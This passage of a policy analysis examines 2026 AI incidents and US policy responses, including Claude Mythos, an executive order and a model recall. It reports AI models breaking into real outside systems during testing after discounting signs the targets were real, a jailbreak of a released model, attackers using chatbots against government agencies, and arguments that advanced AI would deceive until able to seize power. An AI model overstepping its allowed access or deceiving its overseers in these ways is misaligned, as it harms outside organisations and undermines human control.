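In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including whether the models had entered any EU-based organizations. Stanciuc wrote on 6 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers a test that reaches outside systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first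 enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the case the first test of the act's enforcement.

The break-ins do not strictly meet the condition that officials and the public learn of an event together. Any advance notice the Commission had was short. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July and published them on 30 July, so officials can have known about them at most six days before the public. The months before anyone noticed the break-ins mattered more, because the public could no longer watch the event happen and the companies held most of the evidence.

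They could therefore give the first account of what went wrong. In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and blamed a misunderstanding with a company that ran the tests. In September it took a harsher view, calling the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction noting that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report. The explanation affects the remedy, since a badly configured test is a reason to improve test procedures and a model that ignores signs of real harm is a reason to delay its release.

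### The PHP flaws

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many site operators feared that criminals would use AI to work out an attack before sites could update their software.

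TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. There were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

Website operators took emergency action, even though the danger was spread across most of the web and the harm was mostly still potential, because they could protect themselves. Each operator could install an update or close a site for a few hours without anybody's permission, which is much easier than passing a law. Operators also had their own reason to hurry, since a broken website costs its owner money.

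The cause was less useful to advocates of changing AI policy. People had written the faulty code, and AI had helped researchers find it before criminals did. One could conclude either that governments should restrict models that find such flaws or that defenders need more of these models. The fixes also gave officials a reason to move on, since a policy window tends to close when people think the problem is solved. If criminals had used AI to exploit the same two bugs first, the case for restrictions would have been much stronger.

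### Jobs and electricity bills

AI's effects on employment appear mainly as indicators. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The national unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), so most people would not notice an AI effect in that rate.

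The effect is easier to see among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Other countries' figures make the cause less certain. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations has fallen more than elsewhere, but finds no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also weakened in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026).

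Job losses linked to AI are neither sudden nor clearly caused by AI. A company that says it is replacing staff with AI may be cutting costs for other reasons, and a graduate who never gets an interview cannot know whether AI was responsible. Goldman estimates that construction connected to data centres employs 319,000 more people than past trends would predict, so politicians who favour rapid growth can also point to job gains.

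Rising electricity bills are also hard to blame on AI alone, since fuel prices and ageing power lines raise them too. But a data centre is a large building in a particular place, so its neighbours know whom to complain to. That helps explain why AI seemed to influence votes mainly in some local contests in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses and on electricity bills that they blamed on data centres.

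Slow harms can therefore reach the agenda without a focusing event if an election gives politicians a reason to raise them. They seem less likely to produce a crash programme or a ban, because officials face no deadline to decide. That could change if AI layoffs rose from 5,000 a month to several hundred thousand within a season. Each jobs report would then be national news and would put pressure on officials to act quickly, much as COVID case counts did in early 2020.

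### Whether frequent releases make each one ordinary

AI companies release new models so often that a launch hardly counts as rare. Anthropic's four break-ins alone involved four different models, all within about seven months. If Birkland is right that a common type of event loses its power to focus attention, we should not expect any future release to affect policy the way ChatGPT's did.

This argument is persuasive for ordinary launches. A somewhat better chatbot is now covered as technology news, and there are too many for officials to respond to each one. But a release can still be rare, because rarity depends on how people classify an event. A plane crash is rare even though flights are routine. Similarly, a model that can do something alarming for the first time may stand out even if many harmless models preceded it.

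Accidents seem more likely to prompt a government response when they recur. A single break-in could have been one company's mistake. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and the European Commission wrote to dozens of companies after incidents at three of them. O'Donovan's research on floods, cited by DeLeo and colleagues, suggests that a community's policy can be influenced for a short time by nearby jurisdictions' experience as well as its own. Competing AI companies may resemble neighbouring towns in this respect, since an accident at one raises doubts about the rest.

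If such break-ins happened every week, people might come to treat them like ordinary data breaches, which are frequent and seldom change national policy. Nobody knows how many break-ins it would take for that to happen.

### Whether small incidents add up

The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI. Atherton (2026) reports that the database's editors added 148 incidents from May through July 2026. The OECD runs a separate monitor, which counted 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026 and has recently averaged more than 300, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD monitor thus finds nearly as many incidents in a month as the database recorded in all of 2025, so the two clearly count different things.

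Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain why incident counts do not measure risk. A count can rise because each use of AI has become more dangerous, because more people use AI, or because journalists report more of what goes wrong. If AI use doubled between 2024 and 2025 while recorded incidents rose by 55%, incidents per use would have fallen by about 22% (1.55 / 2 ≈ 0.78). Nobody has a reliable figure for total use, so the true rate could have moved either way.

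The dates are also unreliable. Atherton warns that editors sometimes add old cases in batches, and the batch for May to July 2026 included a cluster of reports from Kosovo. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 self-driving car incidents from 2014 to 2025 and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. For these cars, they could check the database against the collision reports that California requires from companies. Even with that check, they concluded that a statistical model could not judge the danger without experts' help.

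They therefore propose that panels of experts assign each type of AI harm to one of six phases, as health agencies do with epidemics. The phases range from harms nobody has yet observed, through rare harms and rapidly spreading ones, to those that have become routine or that safeguards have brought under control. Each phase would call for different measures, such as closer monitoring or mandatory reporting.

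A declaration of this kind could also turn a slow trend into a dated event that the press can report. The researchers describe an accidental example from early 2026, when a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study". One sentence in the blog post had apparently attracted more attention than the incidents had.

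Small incidents can add up, but mostly when they resemble one another. Break-ins at several AI companies, for example, suggest a common weakness. Deepfakes, car crashes and bad medical advice have different victims and remedies, so legislators may respond to each with a separate, narrow law, as many American states have. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 29 states enacted AI laws in the first half of that year, despite federal efforts to stop them.

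### An event that would meet every condition

In June 2026, a panel at a conference in Dublin discussed what kind of shock would move governments to regulate AI. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that the panel focused on cyberattacks, harm to children and failures of critical infrastructure. One speaker, Simon MacDougall, said that the biggest event is not always the one that produces new rules, because timing and the way shocks combine also matter.

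Harm to children is the most emotive of the three. In August 2025 American lawmakers increased their scrutiny of AI companions after a widely reported teenage suicide, and in October California enacted a law on companion chatbots, as Stanford HAI records. The state's legislators had been working on the bill since January, so the death did not prompt it, but the case suggests that an event need not be large to influence policy. However, such harm usually happens in private conversations, one child at a time. Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute told the panel that whistleblowers and companies' internal studies were needed to provide enough evidence for action on social media.

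An infrastructure failure could meet more of the conditions. Another panellist, Gill Whitehead, pointed to Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed within 48 hours in 2023. AI played no part in that collapse, but if automated systems caused a similar run, customers would find out at the same time as regulators, and those customers would be an identifiable group with an obvious grievance.

To pass all seven tests, an AI event would need the following features:

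- It happens within hours or days, at a time that no company has chosen.
- It is a new kind of failure, or far larger than earlier ones.
- It injures people or takes something important from them, or it comes close enough that the danger is hard to deny.
- The victims have something in common, such as living in one city or using one bank.
- They notice the harm themselves, so that neither officials nor an AI company can learn of it long before everyone else.
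- It produces pictures or personal stories that people without technical knowledge can understand.
- Investigators can show within days that an AI system caused the harm, and who was responsible for the system.

An AI system that disabled a single city's hospitals for several days could meet the first six. The last is the hardest to meet at the same time. The companies knew which models were involved in the 2026 break-ins because they had the records, but the public saw almost nothing. Everyone would see the harm from a hospital failure, but establishing the cause might take months. Records of what the system did could shorten that time, if the company had kept them and was willing to hand them over.

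## Claude Mythos and the US government in 2026

The US government acted without a disaster of that kind, as no AI system had disabled a hospital or a bank. Its change in policy began with Claude Mythos. In the spring and summer of 2026, an administration that had opposed nearly all regulation of AI models arranged to test them before release, objected to one company's plans for sharing a model, and forced two models off the market.

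### Policy before April

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. Under that order, the Commerce Department was to collect test results that, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out, would have informed officials about the sort of risk that later alarmed them. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris the next month that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators, in remarks quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

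By early 2026 the government was also in a dispute with Anthropic. The company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so in February the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it. *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen) reports that the military kept using Claude anyway because it struggled to find a replacement. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, had accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" to get regulations that suited it. Some officials therefore had reasons to distrust the company when it announced a dangerous model.

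### The announcement of 7 April

In late March, *Fortune* revealed that Anthropic was developing a powerful family of models called Mythos (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*). On 7 April, the company announced the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It cited the model's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker crash or take over a program.

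Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the fault. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model also built 181 usable attacks from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and calls Anthropic's examples "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes".

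Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million worth of free use. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers got similar tools, which it expected to happen soon. The company had already been discussing the model with US officials.

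### Alarm in the White House

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of leading financial firms to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited the White House. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration wanted wider access to the model for itself. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic made this awkward. By early May, according to Platformer, some officials were phasing out Anthropic's products while others looked for ways to let agencies use them. The NSA was already using Mythos to search for flaws in Microsoft's software.

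In late April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The White House told the company that it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the government as well. Anthropic denied this in a statement to Axios (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). The objection seems to have delayed the expansion more than stopped it, because in June Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organizations in some 15 countries.

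The White House also began to consider a formal government review of new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that some officials wanted the government to see models first without being able to block them. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reported that CAISI deleted the details from its website within days.

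Around the same time, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the planned review to the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down his remarks. Sacks, who still co-chaired a council of outside advisers, replied that Chinese models would have similar hacking abilities within six months. He wanted the government to strengthen American computer systems and leave American AI companies alone.

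### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

The White House invited the leaders of the main AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order on 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had phoned the president that morning without telling other officials. According to Görgen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had also spoken to him since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

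The leaked draft was much milder than Hassett's comparison suggested. Developers could voluntarily let the government examine a powerful model for up to 90 days before release, and the text expressly ruled out a licensing system. Sacks worried that voluntary reviews would become mandatory anyway. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that cancelling the order made arbitrary intervention more likely, because officials would keep dealing with companies through back channels, without settled rules.

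On 2 June Trump signed a revised version in private. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, finds two notable changes. The government's early-access period fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary joined the officials to be consulted. The administration had therefore made most of its concessions before the May draft, when it gave up on licensing and compulsory review.

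The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how a review would work:

- Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
- The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
- A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
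- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order also directs agencies to improve their own defences and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for companies and officials to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. Ferren and Nguyen describe the plan as an attempt to give defenders a head start. They doubt this lead will last long, because other developers will catch up and finding flaws is often easier than getting a school district or water plant to install the fixes.

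### The national security memorandum

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum that pushes the military and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives them 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. It gives other officials 90 days to plan high-security computing facilities and a range for testing AI. It also calls for a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can summon.

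One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system the military depends on. Where the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Both provisions address the problem the Pentagon believed it had with Anthropic in February, though neither names the company. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, told Just Security that the memorandum reflected conflicting impulses, because the government wanted as much commercial AI as possible but feared the limits suppliers might build into it.

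### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview. Approved organizations got Mythos 5, while the public got Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards that passed risky requests to an older model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

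According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which rival models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that if every company had to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would end.

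Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but others also questioned the decision. Bailey (2026) writes in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that the same weakness existed in less capable models that had been public since October 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the warning came from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, whose cloud division was one of Anthropic's original partners on Mythos. Anthropic also still had critics close to the president, including Sacks, who accused the company in a long post of releasing Fable 5 recklessly (*Philadelphia Inquirer*, *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models*, 2026).

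The consulting firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Allied governments also lost access, including some that had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. A week earlier, the US government's own memorandum had said no supplier should be able to cut off the American military in this way.

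The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future model releases, and report malicious activity (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*; Rinehart, 2026, *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*). The department kept the power to restrict access again. OpenAI had also held back its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, and they were cleared a few days after Anthropic's.

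### Access lists from July to December

On 17 July CNBC reported that the government was taking over decisions about which organizations could use the most powerful new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under a programme called Gold Eagle, companies would need approval from a central government body before adding launch partners, according to Quartz (2026). Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. CNBC's account relies on one or two anonymous people. The arrangement it describes goes further than the June order, which has companies and officials choose partners together.

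Anthropic still ran its own access system in the autumn. On 6 October it announced three tiers of access for security professionals, who could apply to use models with fewer restrictions on hacking-related work. It moved Glasswing members into one of these tiers. The arrangement looks less centralized than the July reports suggested, though officials may privately approve some of the users.

By early December the June order still rested on presidential authority alone. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterms and would take control in January. The government's private talks with AI companies had expanded to include cryptography.

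### Was Mythos a focusing event?

Claude Mythos probably does not count as a focusing event under Birkland's definition, because Anthropic chose the announcement date, the partners and the examples, and officials heard about the model's abilities before the public did. Anthropic did not control the leak in March, but officials' most visible reactions came after the April announcement.

The lack of victims is less of a problem, because the definition includes possible harm. The evidence of danger was software flaws that nobody was known to have exploited with Mythos. Anthropic later reported that the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found what it estimated to be 6,202 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Some were certainly real, because the software's maintainers had fixed them. But the people at risk were the users of almost any computer, who hardly form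 a definable community.

Kingdon's looser idea of a symbol fits better. Someone from the national security world told Rinehart, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." That is an exaggeration, since congressional attention to AI had already grown quickly, but the name became shorthand for a danger that officials had found easy to dismiss.

The Mythos case resembles the 1941 MAUD findings on the atomic bomb more than it resembles an oil spill. In both cases specialists told officials what a technology could do before anyone had used it to cause harm, and gave them enough detail to act on. The NSA could also try Mythos itself, so the government did not have to take the word of a company it distrusted.

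None of this explains the recall very well. A private warning about one model's safeguards triggered it in June, and the public learned of the warning only after the government had acted. The April announcement had made officials receptive to such a warning, but the recall, the most forceful action of the year, did not result from a surge of public attention.

### Who joined the problem, the solution and the politics

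Bessent did much to define the problem by presenting AI hacking as a threat to banks. This made it a matter for the Treasury as well as for technology advisers, and the June order assigned the clearinghouse to his department. CSIS thinks this assignment reflects both his role in the spring and the government's concern for the financial sector, but notes that most of the expertise is in other agencies.

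Officials needed only weeks to draft an order because the solution was already available. CAISI had been testing models before release, and most large developers had agreed to take part. Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had proposed a period in which the government could "kick the tires" of a new model. The Pentagon similarly set up ARPA quickly in 1958 by rearranging programmes it already had.

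The politics had become more favourable when Sacks left his post in March. Bessent, Wiles and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, treated Mythos as a national security emergency. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right asked Trump to require testing of advanced models. Most Americans also wanted more federal regulation of AI, according to polls that CSIS cites.

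These conditions produced a voluntary order because the opponents of regulation had better access to the president. Kingdon's framework mainly concerns policy entrepreneurs who open policy windows, but Sacks used the same methods to narrow one. He waited until the last morning to attach the order to a different problem, the race with China. The order was delayed by only 12 days, but the new version gave the government a third as much time to examine a model.

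Anthropic was also a policy entrepreneur. It spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, as Görgen notes. On 10 June Amodei cited Mythos as the prime example of AI's danger to national security and called for mandatory testing by independent experts. Two days later the government restricted his company's models without any such test. Anthropic had helped persuade officials that the danger was real, but it could not control how they responded. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, thought the company had brought the recall on itself by spreading fear.

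Officials used export controls for the recall, as they had long done for AI chips. This required no new law or agreement from Congress. But export controls were a poor fit for the problem, since a jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one.

### From commerce to security

Before Mythos, the administration usually saw AI models as products that American companies should sell as widely as possible. By July it was treating some models as weapons that could fall into the wrong hands. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the "securitisation" of access to frontier AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes the models as instruments of American influence abroad.

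The change was less complete than this suggests, because AI already had an image as a security issue. The government had restricted chip exports for years, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned weapons and surveillance. Officials had worried that China would build better models, and the main change after Mythos was that they also worried about who could use an American one. Trump still cited the older worry about China when he cancelled the signing in May.

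Authority moved too, though not to a single institution. The NSA's power to decide which models the order covers is the best evidence of a change of venue, and Breaking Defense (2026) describes the agency's role as central. Görgen objects that a civilian regulator consults the public, publishes its findings and answers to the courts, while an intelligence agency works in secret. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, would have a smaller role than the administration planned in 2025.

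But the Commerce Department, a trade agency, issued the June directive, using a national security power to block a commercial product. It also negotiated the terms for lifting the directive, and the signed order gave the commerce secretary a place that the draft had not. Unlike the dispute over nuclear power, this one stayed almost entirely inside the executive branch, so critics of the policy gained few new places to challenge it.

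### What Mythos caused

Mythos clearly caused the meeting with the financial executives and the argument over who could use the model. It was also the main reason for the June order, which is almost entirely about hacking and software flaws. But the announcement may have mattered less than what the model could do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos within weeks, so officials would probably have faced the same problem that spring even if Anthropic had not announced it.

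Mythos may have contributed to the testing agreements of 5 May, given their timing, but the agreements extended an existing programme. The national security memorandum is less closely connected to Mythos. It continued a policy of rapid military adoption and replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and its treatment of suppliers reflects the February dispute. Mythos may have made officials more eager to obtain the newest models quickly.

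The recall had several causes, and it is unclear from the available evidence which mattered most. The models descended from Mythos Preview, so everyone knew from the April announcement what a jailbreak might release. Amazon's warning then prompted the recall. The administration's hostility to Anthropic may have made officials quicker to act, but they also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which suggests that they were not simply punishing one company.

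The US government took an equity stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, before Mythos was publicly known. On 5 June, the day he signed the memorandum, Trump said the government might also take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI so that Americans would become partners in the AI "revolution". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg 2026) traces this idea to a proposal Senator Bernie Sanders had made days earlier and to growing anger among Trump's supporters about jobs and the power of technology companies, although the timing suggests a response to Mythos.

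The 5% stake that Sam Altman was reportedly discussing in July would also have done little to help officials deal with a dangerous model. Fear of Mythos may have made a larger public role in AI easier to imagine, but there is little evidence that it led to these proposals.

### Oversight or mobilization?

The government's actions pointed in both directions, and few of them were binding on companies.

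| Date in 2026 | Action | Binding on companies? | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | Objection to wider access to Mythos | No known legal order | Restrained sharing, while agencies sought access themselves |
| 5 May | New testing agreements | No | Little delay |
| 2 June | Executive order on AI and cybersecurity | No | Mild restraint on release, faster use in cyber defence |
| 5 June | National security memorandum | Only through contracts | Faster military and intelligence use |
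| 12–30 June | Export directive | Yes | Stopped two models for 18 days |
| July | Reported approval of partners | Disputed | Restrained early access |

The government's response is mostly oversight and control of access. Its new use of authority comes close to mobilization, but its commitments of money and personnel fall short. The June order provides no new money and has budget officials check whether existing grants could help. It expands a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, but Ferren and Nguyen note that the government had cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially since early 2025.

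The Pentagon's plans come closest to a crash programme. The department was seeking nearly $30 billion to build its own AI infrastructure, about 1.5 times what the federal government had put into AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Congress had not yet appropriated the money, and the request came more from the military's wish to use AI in war than from alarm over Mythos.

The Cairo Review's forecast that the government would gain control by stages fits the episode fairly well. Between April and July officials reached the first two stages, obtaining more information about new models and, for a time, a say over their release. Officials did not take over any company's research, and none of the measures stopped anyone from training a more capable model.

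### How much changed?

Rinehart makes the strongest case that Mythos transformed American policy. He argues that companies used to train, test and release their models freely, and that an "ad hoc licensing regime" is now replacing this arrangement. A company's freedom to release a model had come to depend on secret standards and the government's discretion, although officials had suspended no law. The recall, the terms that ended it and OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 all support this view. Gold Eagle also supports it if CNBC's sources are right about access lists.

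Others think the advocates of light regulation prevailed. CSIS argues that concern about Mythos barely changed the administration's overall approach, since the order asks companies to do what most had already agreed to. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, saw the cancelled signing as evidence that an old attitude had prevailed despite a new danger. Lee wrote on 29 May, before Trump signed the revised order, and CSIS assessed only that order, so neither takes account of the recall.

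Later events also give this side some support. The Commerce Department reversed its directive after 18 days, and no licensing law had followed by early December. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. Low friction helps explain this volatility, because officials could impose the controls with one letter and remove them with another, whereas Congress would have needed months to do either. Because the controls were so easy to reverse, it is hard to call the recall a lasting punctuation.

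SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, whose argument helps to reconcile the two readings. He argues that a president can only ask for models to review, because no existing law clearly lets the government compel companies to submit them. But the recall showed that export controls can take a model away from foreign users, and in practice from everyone. A company that declines a voluntary review therefore has to consider what the Commerce Department might do next.

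This makes the new oversight stronger than the text of the order suggests, but less secure than a licensing system. It depends on companies' fear of a power that officials have used once and that a court might limit. Anthropic objected to the directive but obeyed it at once, and OpenAI agreed to wait, so nobody yet knows what would happen if a developer refused.

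## Does a shock reliably bring drastic action?

The White House treated Claude Mythos as an emergency, yet most of what followed was voluntary or soon reversed. Many people who write about AI still expect that a sufficiently alarming event would make governments act drastically. Their argument makes five claims:

1. A striking AI event will happen.
2. It will seize the attention of people with authority.
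3. Their attention will become policy.
4. The policy will be drastic.
5. Observers can recognize such an event in advance.

Drastic action requires all of the first four claims to hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all four hold would be only about 24% (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The 70% is an invented figure, used to illustrate that an argument can be doubtful as a whole even when each step seems plausible.

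### Will a striking event come?

AI models broke into real companies' systems in 2026, which counts as a shock in a weak sense. It is harder to say whether AI will cause a disaster on the scale of a city-wide blackout while people can still control it. Early writers on AI risk mostly doubted that it would. They reasoned that a system able to seize power would behave well until it was sure of winning, so people would notice nothing wrong until it was too late.

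*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people a second chance. Any disaster that people survived would therefore probably come from a weaker system. AI companies could then blame the disaster on that weakness and offer a smarter system as the remedy.

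More recent writers give two reasons to expect clumsy failures first. Developers replace their models every few months, so a model trying to keep its goals might act before it was ready. Models are also excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so one could misjudge its chances of success. The break-ins of 2026 show that AI systems can misbehave visibly while people can still stop them, though the break-ins were not attempts to seize power.

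A disaster could still come too late to be useful. If someone used AI to start a severe pandemic, governments might spend years dealing with the disease while companies kept improving their models.

### Will people with authority notice?

Some serious incidents attract little notice. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter article from the summer of 2026, describes an attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The article says this should have been the biggest warning to date, but the press hardly covered it. On 1 July researchers identified JadePuffer, a ransomware attacker that the security company Sysdig thought might be the first to automate an attack from start to finish. According to the newsletter, even most AI policy specialists missed the report.

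Three weeks later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and members of Congress reacted within two days. The damage was modest, but a famous company had admitted that its own models acted without a human attacker, which may explain the difference.

Officials can also become alarmed without a new event. Solender (2026) reported on 11 September, in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that warnings from Anthropic insiders had alarmed members of Congress. One House Democrat said Congress should "act with urgency".

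Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that an event warns people only if they already know what it would mean. They imagine an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it decided this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. Some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest.

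The same campaigners think ChatGPT did work as a warning for people who had believed that computers could not hold a conversation. Experiments in which models deceived their trainers worked less well as warnings, because experts immediately disagreed about whether this was the behaviour they had feared. The campaigners conclude that people have to be persuaded before a disaster happens, and they think it is callous to hope for one.

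Kingdon observed that events hold attention when they confirm an existing worry, which supports this argument. But if an event can persuade only those who already agree, it is hard to see what it adds. Mythos suggests a less demanding version, in which people need only understand the kind of harm involved. Many of the officials it alarmed had dismissed warnings about AI, but they already knew what hackers could do to a bank, so they could see the danger without a theory of superintelligence.

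*warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a blog post from July 2026, also questions whether a public whose political groups get their news from separate feeds can still recognize a common warning. If it can't, that would be a serious obstacle to a law that needed broad support, but much less of one to a decision by a president and a few advisers.

### Does attention become policy?

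Political scientists have tested this claim most thoroughly with natural disasters. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) examined 85 countries that had joined a United Nations effort to reduce disaster risk. Each country scored its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as setting up early warning systems. The researchers calculated how much each country's average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015.

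They then compared these changes with the disasters each country had suffered from 2007 to 2011, measured by the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. Because some countries have far more disasters than others, they divided each figure by the country's own long-term average, calculated from a database of 10,976 events going back to 1970. If disasters lead to reform, countries that had an unusually bad few years should have improved their policies more than the rest.

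About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with worse disasters did not report more of it. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative for all four measures. It stayed much the same when the researchers changed the period they used for the long-term average, or allowed for national income, the type of disaster and each country's starting score.

Chile and Japan show how much countries with similar experiences can differ. Both are rich, and both suffered economic losses several times their 30-year average. Chile reported the second-largest improvement of all 85 countries, while Japan reported none, even though its losses included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami.

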